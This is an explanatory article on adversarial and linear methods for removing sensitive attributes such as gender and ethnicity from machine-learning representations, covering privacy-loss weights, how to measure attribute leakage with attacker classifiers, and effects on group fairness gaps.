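# Privacy, fairness and utility when sensitive attributes are removed from learned representations: what tuning the loss weights can and cannot show

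## What does the weight on a privacy loss control?

Most machine-learning systems first convert an input, such as a photograph, a text or a customer record, into a vector of numbers called a representation (or embedding), and every later stage works from that vector. Representations tend to contain more information than their purpose requires, often including a sensitive attribute such as the person's gender or ethnicity. For more than a decade, researchers have tried to train representations that lack such an attribute, some to stop outsiders from inferring it (privacy) and others to stop decisions from depending on it (fairness).

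Many of these methods add a privacy loss to the training loss. The privacy loss is high when the representation reveals the sensitive attribute, and it is multiplied by a number called the privacy weight. A common experiment is the weight sweep, which trains one model for each of several weights and plots privacy, equal treatment of groups and task performance against each other. The weight sets how much task performance the model will give up in training for a given gain against one particular classifier. It does not set a level of privacy, because the privacy that results also depends on the rest of the set-up.

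### Who can infer the attribute, and from what

A face recognition network turns a photograph into a vector. The system stores one vector per enrolled person as a template and checks a new photograph by comparing vectors. Nobody trains the network to recognise gender, but the templates still contain information about it. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on ordinary templates, and the best one identified the gender of people it had never seen with 96.0% accuracy, averaged over women and men. For a four-way ethnicity label, where guessing gives 25%, the figure was 90.0%.

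The attacker here has obtained the templates, through theft or sharing, and knows the gender of some of the people in the collection. It is reasonable to assume that an attacker knows some labels. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a release of vectors computed from chest X-rays for detecting a collapsed lung. A participating hospital could train a classifier on its own patients' records and then infer which other patients had a chest tube, a sign of past invasive treatment. Recommender systems have the same problem, because the vectors they keep for each user often encode gender and age (*FedAU2*, Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025).

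A face template cannot hide gender perfectly. A person's gender label goes with their identity, so a template that identifies the person exactly also determines the label, and an attacker who already has a labelled template of the same person can find it by matching the two. Öztürk and colleagues therefore count only guesses about people outside the attacker's training data. Even so, the argument implies that removing gender must reduce recognition accuracy somewhat, and the weight is one way to set how much.

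### The objective and one training step

Training involves three networks. The encoder computes the representation, the task classifier uses it to predict the system's intended output, and the training adversary uses it to predict the sensitive attribute. The training adversary is used only to train the encoder. An attacker is a separate classifier that someone trains later, on the finished representations. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) describes the training adversary as a proxy for an adversary that is unknown during training. If the training adversary fails to predict the attribute, that does not prove that the attribute is gone from the representation.

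Both classifiers have a loss, usually cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer. A coin-flip's 50% costs 0.69, a confident and correct 90% costs 0.11. The whole objective is then

task loss − λ × adversary loss + μ × fairness penalty

where λ is the privacy weight and μ the fairness weight. Training changes the encoder and the task classifier to make this expression small. It changes the adversary to make the adversary's own loss small, which pulls the other way because that loss enters with a minus sign. The fairness penalty is optional. It can be a difference between groups, computed directly, or it can come from another adversary, as in the set-up of Paul, Mathew and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trade-offs in Computer Vision Between Attribute Privacy, Fairness and Utility*.

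Most implementations use a technique that Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) introduced in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* to make a network's features look alike across two sources of images. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) used it to hide gender in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*. They place a function J between the encoder and the adversary. In the forward pass, J leaves a representation h unchanged, so J(h) = h. In the backward pass, when training works out how each parameter affected the loss, J multiplies the gradient by −λ.

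1. The encoder computes representations for a small batch of people. The task classifier and the adversary each make their predictions from them.
2. Training compares the predictions with the true labels, which gives a task loss and an adversary loss.
3. Each classifier's parameters move a little in the direction that lowers its own loss, so the adversary gets better at predicting gender.
4. Both gradients continue into the encoder, the task gradient unchanged and the adversary's gradient multiplied by −λ. The encoder's parameters move to lower the task loss and raise the adversary's.

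An invented example shows what λ does in the last step. Suppose that increasing one encoder parameter would raise the task loss at a rate of 0.30 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.20. The net gradient is 0.30 − 0.20λ. At λ = 0.5 it is positive, so the update lowers the parameter, which favours the task. At λ = 1.5 the two terms cancel. At λ = 3 the gradient is negative, so the update raises the parameter, which favours hiding. If the adversary has trained badly and its gradient is only 0.02, the balance point moves from 1.5 to 15, and the same reported weight of 3 favours the task.

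Implementations also differ in what the weight affects. In Ganin and Lempitsky's updates, λ acts only on the encoder. In the follow-up, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), λ also multiplies the adversary's own step, so a small weight also slows the adversary's learning. Li and colleagues use gradient reversal on users' own devices and apply it only for users whose attribute the adversary currently predicts correctly, so the effective weight in that step is zero for everyone else.

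Papers also differ in their notation. Roy and Boddeti write α for the privacy weight, while Paul and colleagues write α for the fairness weight and β for the privacy weight. In Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2020), *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness*, the multiplier applies to the information that the representation should keep, so a larger value means less removal. That paper's sweep from 1 to 50 therefore runs in the opposite direction to a sweep of λ here.

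### Making the adversary unsure rather than wrong

Raising the adversary's loss is a flawed objective because the loss keeps rising after the adversary has reached chance. With two groups, an adversary that gives the correct gender a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 1% has a loss of 4.6, so the second scores better on this objective. But an adversary that is nearly always wrong about gender still reveals it, because anyone can recover the attribute by flipping the adversary's answers.

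Roy and Boddeti illustrate this with three categories, of which the first is correct. One adversary assigns them probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5, and another assigns 0.33 to each. Their losses are identical because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct category, but only the uneven prediction carries information. Entropy distinguishes the two predictions because it is highest when the probabilities are equal. It is 1.01 for the uneven prediction and 1.10 for the uniform one.

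Their variant therefore leaves the adversary's training as it was and changes what the encoder trains on, to

task loss − λ × entropy of the adversary's prediction

so that the encoder moves toward representations from which the adversary's best answer is an even split. The encoder's step no longer needs the true gender label, which is handy when only some people's labels are available. Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, still divide the field into these two approaches, maximum loss and maximum entropy. They add a version for attributes with many categories that concentrates the uncertainty on categories that resemble each other and so are harder to tell apart.

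TEMPER is also an entropy method. It learns a linear map from the original template to a shorter one, and its adversary takes three training steps for each step of the map. Each batch contains the same number of people from each group. This balance matters because an adversary with no information about a person's group should predict an even split only when the groups are equally common.

### What a weight of zero and a very large weight do

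At λ = 0, the adversary has no effect on the encoder, and training produces an ordinary task model. Nothing in training pushes the encoder to keep or remove gender information, so that information can remain, as the 96.0% in the face example shows.

When the weight is very large, the task loss hardly counts. The privacy loss alone has a trivial solution, which is to map every input to the same output. Öztürk and colleagues describe this for face templates, where giving everyone the same template hides gender but also makes it impossible to identify anyone. This failure is called representation collapse, in which all inputs get nearly the same vector and both the attribute and the task information are lost.

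A small calculation shows how the objective can come to favour a representation that is useless for the task. Suppose we use the entropy version with two groups and a yes/no task with equally many of each answer, and only two representations are available. The first solves the task perfectly, for a task loss of 0, but lets the adversary assign 90% probability to one gender, for an entropy of 0.33. The second is the same vector for everyone, so its task loss and entropy are both 0.69. The first scores −0.33λ and the second 0.69 − 0.69λ. Lower is better, so the objective favours the second when λ is above about 1.9. Real encoders have many options in between, possibly including one that hides gender and keeps most of the task performance, but training may not find it.

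This is why some methods add a term only to penalize collapse. TEMPER's term keeps the similarity between two templates of the same person close to what it was before the transformation. Identical templates have a similarity of exactly 1, which templates from two real photographs of a person almost never have, so the term penalizes collapse. The effect of a given λ therefore also depends on the weight on this term, which is 100 in TEMPER.

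### Four measures from one table

Readers ultimately want to know how the finished model performs on the measures that papers report, rather than the values of the losses above. This section computes these measures from invented counts. In the example, a company uses a model to select applicants for interview, and an attacker trains a classifier on the model's representations to guess each applicant's gender.

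| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 200 |
| Qualified | 40 | 100 |
| Qualified and selected | 28 | 85 |
| Unqualified but selected | 6 | 15 |
| Attacker guesses gender correctly | 70 | 180 |

Utility is performance on the intended task, measured here by accuracy. The model's predictions are correct for 82 women (28 + 54) and 170 men (85 + 85), which is 252 of 300 applicants, or 84%.

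Leakage is how well the strongest attacker predicts the attribute. The attacker is right about 70% of the women and 90% of the men, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 80%. Its plain accuracy would be 83%, but an attacker that always answers "man" would reach 67% on that measure because about two-thirds of the people are men. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, which is chance. Some papers instead report the AUROC, which is the probability that the attacker's score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Chance is again 50%. Measured leakage depends heavily on how thoroughly researchers search for a strong attacker. Öztürk and colleagues take the highest result from four families of attacker, whereas Paul and colleagues train one linear classifier.

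The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the share of people who get the positive decision. The model selects 34 of 100 women and 100 of 200 men, so the gap is 50% − 34% = 16 percentage points.

The equal opportunity gap is the difference between groups in the true positive rate, the share of qualified people whom the model selects. The model selects 28 of 40 qualified women (70%) and 85 of 100 qualified men (85%), so the gap is 15 points. A model that made no errors would have no equal opportunity gap, but it would still have a demographic parity gap of 10 points, because the base rate (the share of a group that is qualified) is 40% for women and 50% for men.

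The demographic parity gap and the equal opportunity gap can differ widely on real data. Beutel and colleagues used census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Without an adversary, their model had an accuracy of 82.3%, a demographic parity gap of 19.1 points and an equal opportunity gap of 5.9 points. They also argue that the privacy loss acts on a different gap depending on whose data the adversary is trained on. Training it on everyone pushes the model toward equal shares of positive decisions across groups, while training it only on the truly positive cases pushes toward equal true positive rates. The same λ on the same attribute can therefore target different gaps in two papers.

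Face recognition has no single yes/no label per person, so it needs its own measure of utility. The usual measure is the true match rate, the share of photograph pairs showing the same person that the system accepts, at a threshold where it also accepts a fixed small share of pairs showing different people. At a threshold that allowed one false match per thousand, the network in TEMPER accepted 97.6% of same-person pairs before any sensitive attribute was removed. Fairness then means similar error rates for each group at a common threshold.

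### Hiding and equalising: one attribute or two

Papers on privacy and fairness use two experimental designs. Beutel and colleagues hide gender and measure equal treatment across gender. Paul and colleagues hide one attribute and equalise performance across another. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they hide skin tone and compare the model's performance for women and men. On chest X-rays, they hide race and compare age groups. Their design needs both a privacy weight and a fairness weight. They try each weight at zero and at ten values between 0.01 and 10, in every combination, with three training runs per combination.

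When the attribute to be hidden is also the one across which outcomes are to be equalised, full privacy implies one form of fairness. If the representation is statistically independent of gender, so is every decision computed from it alone, and the demographic parity gap is zero whatever the task classifier does. The equal opportunity gap can still be large. Demographic parity does not imply privacy, because a model can select women and men at equal rates even when everyone's gender can be inferred from its representation.

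Hiding skin tone, by contrast, does not logically require any change in the gender gap. If the gap changes as the weight on hiding skin tone rises, the cause must be contingent, such as a correlation between the two attributes in the data or a loss of task information. It therefore seems a mistake to treat results from both designs as evidence on a single question of whether privacy and fairness conflict.

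Both designs concern attribute privacy, meaning what a person's representation reveals about that person. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one training record can influence the trained model. Neither guarantee replaces the other. Li and colleagues point out that differential privacy cannot selectively remove one attribute, and *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (2025) reports that face embeddings under differential privacy still leaked substantial information about attributes such as gender, age and ethnicity.

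### Removal without a weight

Some methods have no λ. The best known comes from *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, and it edits finished representations with a formula instead of training against an adversary. It relies on an exact result about linear classifiers, which score a person by a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates. Such a classifier's average score for a group is therefore its score at the group's mean. If women and men have the same mean representation, no linear classifier can predict gender with lower expected loss than one that gives everybody the same answer, but some linear classifier can if the means differ.

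LEACE therefore makes the means equal while changing the representations as little as possible on average. It first rescales the representations so that they vary equally in all directions. It then finds the direction that correlates with the attribute, sets every representation to the overall average along that direction, and undoes the rescaling.

Strength in this family of methods means the number of directions removed. For an attribute with two groups, LEACE removes at most one, as He and colleagues explain, so the user cannot adjust its strength. For 18 parts of speech in a language model, it removed 17. An older method, INLP, trains a linear classifier, deletes the directions the classifier uses and repeats for as many rounds as the user chooses. In the same experiment, 20 rounds removed 360 directions but not quite all of the part-of-speech information. *Operational Abstractions of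 Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes a third method, RLACE, as an adversarial game with a limit on the number of directions.

Removing a sensitive attribute from a representation can cause little loss in accuracy. Using LEACE to remove gender from vectors of short biographies lowered accuracy at predicting the person's profession only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and reduced a summary of the true positive rate gaps across professions from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier on the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the summary gap to 0.158.

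The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Öztürk and colleagues found that, on face templates, LEACE reduced a linear attacker's balanced accuracy on gender from 65.1% to 48.0%, about chance. A neural-network attacker scored 95.8% before the edit and 96.0% after.

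## How can one tell that an attribute has really been removed?

A team that tested LEACE on face templates with only the linear attacker would have reported success. Any leakage figure describes one attempt to predict the attribute, so its value as evidence depends on which classifier was used, when it was trained, and on whose data and which vectors.

### What an attacker's score can establish

Suppose a classifier uses the representation to predict the gender of people it wasn't trained on, with 60% balanced accuracy, and the test is large enough to rule out luck. Then the representation encodes gender, even if other classifiers fail to predict it. A score of 50%, which is no better than chance, is much weaker evidence that gender has been removed. The classifier may have been too simple, badly trained or short of data, and a different one might score 90%.

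*Conditional probing* (2021) gives the extreme example of an encrypted document, which contains exactly as much information about its topic as the readable version, yet practically any classifier would fail to predict the topic from it.

Information theory puts a number on the case where the attacker succeeds. The entropy H(C) of an attribute C measures how uncertain we are about a person's group before seeing the representation R. For two equally large groups it is 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The mutual information I(C; R) is the amount by which the representation reduces this uncertainty, and it is zero only if the two are statistically independent. It is hard to compute for vectors with hundreds of coordinates, but an attacker's average log loss L on new people gives a lower bound:

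I(C; R) ≥ H(C) − L

The log loss is the same cross-entropy that the classifiers minimise in training. The best predictor would give, for each vector, the true share of women among people with that vector. Its average loss is H(C | R), the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. Any other predictor's average loss is H(C | R) plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of its probabilities from the true shares, which is never negative. So L is at least H(C | R), and H(C) − L is at most H(C) − H(C | R), the mutual information.

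Öztürk and colleagues computed these quantities for ordinary face templates. The entropy of gender in their test set was 0.681 nats. A neural network had a log loss of 0.299, so the templates contain at least 0.382 nats about gender, or 56% of the entropy. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, had a log loss of 0.622, which gives a bound of only 9%. Both bounds are correct, but the second is far too low to be useful. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) concludes that the classifier that predicts best gives the best estimate, because it has the smallest mismatch penalty.

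Accuracy also gives a bound, but a looser one, as *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) points out. In an invented example, the vectors reveal gender with certainty for 12% of people and nothing about the rest. The best attacker is right about those 12% and half of the other 88%, so its accuracy is 56%, which is close to chance even though 12% of people have no privacy. From that accuracy alone, Fano's inequality, a standard result, guarantees only that at least 0.007 nats have leaked, about 1% of the entropy. An attacker with well-calibrated probabilities would have a log loss of 0.610, which gives a bound of 0.083 nats, or 12%.

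Log loss has its own weakness because it punishes overconfidence heavily. On one set of TEMPER templates, the neural network had a log loss of 1.057, worse than the 0.681 it would have got by predicting the overall group shares for everybody. The bound is then negative and uninformative. The network's balanced accuracy was 54.5%, which does show some leakage. Öztürk and colleagues use balanced accuracy as their main measure partly for this reason.

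Zero mutual information seems a needlessly strict goal, because nobody will break the encryption in the example above. But anyone who claims removal by a weaker standard has to specify which attackers the claim covers. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) uses the information that a stated family of classifiers, such as linear ones, can extract, which is never more than the mutual information. LEACE's guarantee that this information is zero covers only linear classifiers.

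### Why the training adversary cannot be the judge

The training adversary's accuracy is the most convenient measure of leakage, because training produces it anyway, but it is also the least trustworthy. The encoder is trained to make this particular classifier fail. That can happen because the encoder removes the attribute, or because it moves the attribute to a part of the representation that the classifier, with its current parameters, does not use. In the second case, a new classifier trained after the encoder is frozen can still recover the attribute.

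Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained text encoders on about 166,000 tweets to predict either sentiment (defined by the tweet's emojis, which they then deleted) or whether the tweet mentioned another user. The attribute to hide was the tweet author's race, which another model had estimated from the author's location and choice of words, so the label partly reflects dialect. A second collection, of 160,000 tweets by 436 users, was labeled by hand for gender and age. In the main experiments, every task label and every attribute was split evenly, so chance accuracy was 50%.

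An encoder trained only to predict sentiment let an attacker identify race with 64.5% accuracy. Elazar and Goldberg then added a training adversary with gradient reversal. The adversary's accuracy soon fell to around 50% and stayed there, as it would if race had been completely removed. After 50 passes through the data, it was 49.0%. They then froze the encoder and trained an attacker with the same architecture as the adversary on the same tweets, and it reached 56.0%. On another 166,000 tweets that were not used in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7%. For the other combinations of task and attribute, attackers scored between 57.3% and 63.1% while the training adversary was near chance.

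Information about the attribute also survived in the representations of the training tweets, so the encoder and adversary had not merely failed to generalise. Elazar and Goldberg checked this by training attackers on 90% of the training tweets and testing them on the remaining 10%, where the attackers scored between 58.1% and 64.3%.

The leakage was also uneven across tweets. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race experiment with ten random starts. For 776 of about 10,000 tweets, at least nine of the ten attackers gave the correct label. Independent random guesses would have produced about 110 such tweets. The 776 tweets tended to contain rarer words than tweets on which the attackers split evenly. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that rare words typical of one group appeared too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to hide them.

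They also tried to fix the problem by strengthening the adversary, starting with the privacy weight. The table shows the later attacker's accuracy at each weight. A score of 42.8% is as informative as one of 57.2%, because flipping every answer turns one into the other.

| Privacy weight | Race (sentiment task) | Gender (mention task) | Age (mention task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
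| 0.5 | 56.8% | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| 1 | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| 1.5 | 57.4% | 54.9% | 56.8% |
| 2 | 57.3% | 42.8% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 56.4% | 43.7% |
| 5 | task not learned | 56.5% | 53.2% |

Increasing the weight did not reliably reduce leakage. For race, raising it from 1 to 3 increased the attacker's accuracy by four points, and at a weight of 5 the encoder no longer learned the sentiment task. With 10,000 test tweets, the sampling error is only about half a point, but another random start might change the ordering of neighbouring weights, so little can be concluded from which weight is best in each column.

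Giving the adversary a bigger hidden layer had equally mixed results. None of the larger sizes helped with race. The largest, with 8,000 units instead of 300, lowered gender leakage from 58.5% to 55.4%. For age, 5,000 units led to 60.2% leakage, slightly more than with no adversary.

No configuration removed race entirely, but using several adversaries at once, each with its own random initialization, reduced leakage the most. Race leakage was 57.4% with two adversaries and 54.8% with five. With ten, the model could not learn the main task. When race and sentiment were correlated in the data, five adversaries again lowered leakage slightly, from 60.6% to 58.6%, while every other change that left the task learnable increased it.

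### Four kinds of attacker on face templates

The TEMPER study measures leakage much more thoroughly. Öztürk and colleagues trained their own method and most of the earlier methods they compared it with on VGGFace2, a collection of 3.1 million labelled photographs of 8,631 people. They then held each method fixed, trained attackers on the transformed templates of those photographs, and tested the attackers on other people. The gender test used 33,584 face images of 3,527 people from the IJB-C collection. The ethnicity test used 38,676 images of 10,877 people from RFW, which has four groups of roughly equal size. They excluded test subjects who shared a name with someone in VGGFace2.

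The four families of attacker, of which the highest score counts as the leakage, were:

- a neural network with four hidden layers
- logistic regression
- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the most similar labelled templates and takes a vote
- a support vector classifier, which can draw curved boundaries between groups

The other attackers are still needed because the neural network is not always the strongest. It was the strongest on 127 of 196 settings of earlier methods, but the support vector classifier was the strongest on 46. Among the 41 TEMPER settings with higher privacy weights, logistic regression was the strongest on 14. In one experimental model, the neural network scored exactly 50.0% and the nearest-neighbour classifier 64.3%.

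Taking the highest of several noisy scores pushes the result upwards. One method's output had collapsed until it contained almost no information about the input, yet its measured gender leakage was still 50.5%. Öztürk and colleagues estimated this effect by shuffling the labels between people 1,000 times and recomputing the maximum each time. Depending on the setting, the score that only 2.5% of shuffles exceeded was between 50.0% and 51.4% for gender, and between 25.4% and 25.7% for ethnicity. They call leakage "near chance" up to 52.5% for gender and 27.5% for ethnicity, slightly above those scores.

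They also repeated the comparison between a training adversary and a later attacker, using an early variant of their method. Across four privacy weights from 10 to 10,000, the training adversary scored at most 51.8% on gender, while a neural network trained afterwards scored at least 62.2%.

The design of this variant partly explains the result. Its privacy loss was computed on a vector with random noise added, but the system stored the vector without noise, rescaled to length 1. The encoder could therefore lower the loss by making the differences between people small relative to the noise. At a weight of 10,000, a typical coordinate varied by about 0.001 between images, while the noise was at least 0.135. A new attacker scored 50.9% on the noisy vectors and 62.2% on the stored ones, because shrinking the differences does not remove them, and anyone with the noise-free vectors can scale them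 back up. Noise can put an upper limit on the information in a vector, which an attacker's failure cannot establish, but the limit applies only if the system stores the noisy vector.

At a weight of 10, noise explains much less. Even on the noisy vectors, a new attacker reached 75.6% while the training adversary reached 51.5%, because the adversary was a poor classifier of the encoder's output.

### Whose data the attacker trains on

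In the tests so far, the face attackers were trained on the same VGGFace2 photographs as the removal method. This favours the method, which has learned to suppress the cues that predict the attribute in those photographs. Öztürk and colleagues therefore split each test collection into two halves with no people in common, trained attackers on one half and tested them on the other.

For one TEMPER setting, with 128 dimensions and a privacy weight of 3, ethnicity leakage rose from 36.2% to 53.4%, although the new attackers had fewer than 20,000 templates to learn from, compared with 3.1 million before. About 77% of the ethnicity-labelled photographs in VGGFace2 are labelled Caucasian, so cues specific to the other groups may have escaped removal, though the experiment does not test this explanation. The ranking of methods also changed. This setting had the best recognition accuracy among methods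 leaking at most 40%, but it now leaked more than the settings of three rivals from the same comparison, which leaked 49.8% or less. Every TEMPER ethnicity setting tested this way exceeded the 27.5% threshold. The claim of near-chance ethnicity leakage holds only against attackers trained on VGGFace2, as the paper states.

For gender, the new attackers were often weaker than the earlier ones. On the noise variant at a weight of 1,000, they scored 55.5%, compared with 70.4% for the earlier attackers, presumably because closer data did not make up for having much less of it. An evaluation needs both kinds of attacker because neither is always stronger.

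The attacker should also be tested on the vectors that an intruder would obtain. IJB-C templates combine several photographs of a person, which averages out some of the variation between pictures. For the TEMPER setting with the best recognition accuracy among those near chance on gender, the highest score among three attacker families was 52.0% on single photographs and 52.9% on the combined templates. The difference is small, but it crosses the 52.5% threshold.

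### Attackers that fail for technical reasons

Even a large neural network can fail to recover a sensitive attribute if its inputs are badly scaled. Suppose that one coordinate averages 0.801 for women and 0.803 for men, with a spread of 0.001 within each group. The groups differ clearly, but all the inputs are close to 0.8, so a network with ordinary starting parameters learns to separate them very slowly. Standardising fixes this by subtracting the coordinate's overall average and dividing by its overall standard deviation, which moves the group averages to about −0.7 and +0.7. This is reversible, so it neither adds nor removes information.

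Unequal group sizes make matters worse. A classifier that has learned nothing yet can lower its loss by always favouring the larger group, and it may never learn more than that. The usual remedy is to weight the training examples so that each group counts equally.

Öztürk and colleagues demonstrated both effects by deliberately training a network without standardising its inputs or weighting the groups. On the noise variant at a weight of 1,000, different people's templates were all nearly the same vector. The network trained without these steps labelled every test image male, for a balanced accuracy of 50.0%. Their regular network, which used standardised inputs and weighted groups, scored 70.4% on the same templates.

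The careless network can also fail when it doesn't give the same answer for every training example. On templates from an older removal method, which deletes the coordinates most useful for predicting the attribute, it reached 89.3% accuracy on the ethnicity training data. It then labelled 96.1% of the RFW images Caucasian, although only a quarter are, and its balanced accuracy was 27.3%, against 40.4% for the regular network. Such an attacker is particularly misleading in a weight sweep, because a large privacy weight tends to squeeze the representations together, and measured leakage can then drop only because the scale has changed.

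Imbalanced data can also make an attacker look too strong. Elazar and Goldberg built a dataset in which 80% of the positive tweets came from men and 80% of the negative ones from women. An attacker that detected only sentiment would guess gender correctly 80% of the time. They therefore trained and tested their attackers on balanced data to measure what the representation revealed about gender beyond its correlation with sentiment, which is called conditional leakage.

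### Attacking the scores instead of the representation

In some studies, the attacker sees only the model's final output, such as the probability that a person in a photograph is smiling. This is a realistic test for a service that outsiders can query but not inspect, but it reveals little about the representation used to produce the output.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, ran both attacks on classifiers that detect smiles in CelebA photographs, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They trained one classifier on data with a 9:1 ratio of majority to minority groups, and another with a method to make its errors more equal between women and men.

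| Attacker's accuracy on gender | From output scores | From the representation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 56.5% | 83.4% |
| After the fairness method | 47.5% | 82.9% |

Judged by the scores, the fairness method had removed gender. An attacker with the representation barely noticed the difference.

A yes/no smile classifier outputs two probabilities that sum to one, so its output is effectively a single number. An attacker can do little more than choose a threshold and guess one gender above it and the other below. If women and men have similar distributions of smile scores, no threshold works well. The representation has many coordinates, and those that encode gender can remain in it even if the smile classifier does not use them. Since the score is computed from the representation, it can never contain more information about gender than the representation does, and it will usually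 contain far less.

Testing the current model alone can understate the risk, even for a service that reveals only scores. Tian and colleagues describe an attacker who records a model's scores before and after its owner makes it fairer. The update shifts scores differently for different groups, and Tian and colleagues report that attacks using both sets of scores are more effective than attacks using one.

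## What happens to group fairness as the privacy weight rises?

As models were pushed harder to hide a sensitive attribute, gaps between groups have narrowed, widened or stayed the same, sometimes within one experiment. The most direct test, a 2023 study that tried a grid of privacy and fairness weights, found no consistent pattern. Newer studies mostly report narrower gaps, but they either vary something other than a privacy weight or compare only one strength of removal with none. The narrower gaps also often come with more errors for every group.

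### Two weights on four image tasks

Paul and colleagues trained each model against two adversaries, one for the attribute to be hidden and one for the attribute whose groups should get equal performance. Their grid has 121 combinations of weights, or 363 models per task with the repeated runs. The four tasks were:

- **CelebA age:** classifying celebrities' ages from photographs, while hiding skin tone and comparing women with men
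- **CelebA face recognition:** matching photographs to identities, with the same two attributes
- **EyePACS:** deciding from a photograph of the retina whether a patient needs referral for diabetic eye disease, while hiding the photograph's quality (which can give away a poorly equipped clinic) and comparing skin tones
- **CheXpert:** detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, while hiding race and comparing age groups

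The gap is the largest difference between any two groups in accuracy for the age task, or in true positive rate for the other tasks. For the age and eye tasks, Paul and colleagues skewed the training data so that an ordinary model would treat the groups unequally. They then tested on images balanced across the task label and both attributes.

| Task | Gap with both weights at zero | Correlation of gap and leakage | Effect of the highest privacy weights alone |
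|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA age | 9.3 points | −0.14 | Wider gap |
| EyePACS | 21.0 points | −0.19 | Wider gap |
| CelebA face recognition | 7.5 points | 0.15 | Slightly narrower gap |
| CheXpert | 25.0 points | 0.03 | Slightly narrower gap |

A positive correlation means that models with less leakage also tended to have smaller gaps. All four correlations are weak, and even for EyePACS, a straight-line relationship with leakage accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the gap. If each of the 121 weight combinations is treated as an independent result, chance alone would put 95% of correlations between about -0.18 and 0.18. Counting all 363 models separately narrows that range to about -0.10 to 0.10, but models with neighbouring weights are hardly independent.

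The last column is more informative because its models have no fairness weight, so only training to hide the other attribute could have changed the gap. On the age and eye tasks, the gap was narrower than in the ordinary model at moderate privacy weights but wider at the highest ones, perhaps because strong removal also destroys task information that one group depends on more.

A loss of overall performance doesn't obviously explain the widening. Accuracy on the age task changed little across the grid. When Paul and colleagues raised the privacy weight, the true positive rate never fell on EyePACS, though it fell slightly on face recognition.

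The fairness weight had a much stronger effect on the gap than the privacy weight did. The smallest gap anywhere in the grid was 4.1 points for CelebA age, 1.9 for face recognition, 8.0 for EyePACS and 14.6 for CheXpert. On every task except CheXpert, the fairest model used both weights. Paul and colleagues take this as a sign that intervening on several attributes can help fairness. This is weak evidence, though, because 100 of the 121 combinations have both weights above zero and only ten have a fairness weight alone. The smallest gap would probably fall in the larger set even if the privacy weight had no effect.

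The fairness weight also affected leakage, in opposite directions on different tasks. On the CelebA age task, it made skin tone easier to predict. On CheXpert, the adversary that predicted age usually reduced the leakage of race more than the adversary that predicted race did. The age adversary never predicts race, so its advantage probably arises because the two attributes overlap in the data or because the extra training pressure degrades the representation.

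### How far the grid can be trusted

None of the 1,452 models came close to hiding its sensitive attribute. The table shows the leakage of the ordinary model and the lowest leakage found at any setting of the loss weights.

| Task | Both weights at zero | Lowest in the grid | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA age | 82.5% | 70.3% | 50% |
| EyePACS | 79.8% | 67.8% | 33% |
| CelebA face recognition | 69.9% | 65.4% | 50% |
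| CheXpert | 38.7% | 33.5% | 25% |

The best models removed between 23% and 38% of the leakage above chance. The results at the highest privacy weights therefore reflect only partial removal, and the fairness gap might behave differently if nearly all the leakage were removed.

The true leakage was probably even higher than measured, because the only attacker was a linear classifier, which can miss much of what a neural network finds. If training with some privacy weights mainly moved the attribute into a form that a linear classifier cannot use, then part of the measured improvement in privacy is not real, and the same is true of any measured relationship between privacy and fairness.

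Paul and colleagues also gave both adversaries the true task label along with the representation, while the attacker received only the representation. The encoder therefore only had to hide what the representation revealed about the sensitive attribute beyond what the label already did. On the X-rays, where the test data were not balanced, an attacker could use any association between race and disease that training did not push the encoder to remove.

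Paul and colleagues report the effects of the weights as medians over bands. "High" covers weights from 1 to 10, which are four of the ten nonzero values, and "medium" covers 0.1 to 0.5. A median over a tenfold range can hide a sharp change within it, such as a gap that widens only at a weight of 10.

A correlation can completely miss a curved relationship. Suppose that raising the privacy weight lowers leakage from 80% to 75%, 70%, 65% and 60%, while the fairness gap goes from 9 points to 7, 6, 7 and 9. The correlation between leakage and the gap is exactly zero, even though the weight affects the gap, which is smallest at the middle setting. The results on the age and eye tasks resemble this invented pattern. The correlations also mix the effects of two weights, since the fairness weight moves the gap up and down at every level of the privacy weight.

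Finally, Paul and colleagues never measured the gap across the attribute they hid, so results of both signs are unsurprising. The grid is best read as early evidence that the sign can vary between tasks and weights. A practitioner can't use it to predict how hiding gender would affect the treatment of women.

### False matches and missed matches in face recognition

In a newer study of face templates, Öztürk and colleagues compared the rates of false matches and missed matches (failures to recognise the same person in two photographs) for women and men. They used the same threshold for both groups, which let through about one false match per thousand comparisons between different people. They report the rates with and without attribute removal at only one TEMPER setting, with 62 dimensions and a privacy weight of 3, so their results do not show how the rates change as the weight rises.

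| | No removal | TEMPER | Dimension reduction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender leakage | 96.0% | 57.0% | 58.4% |
| False matches per 1,000, women | 2.7 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| False matches per 1,000, men | 1.5 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
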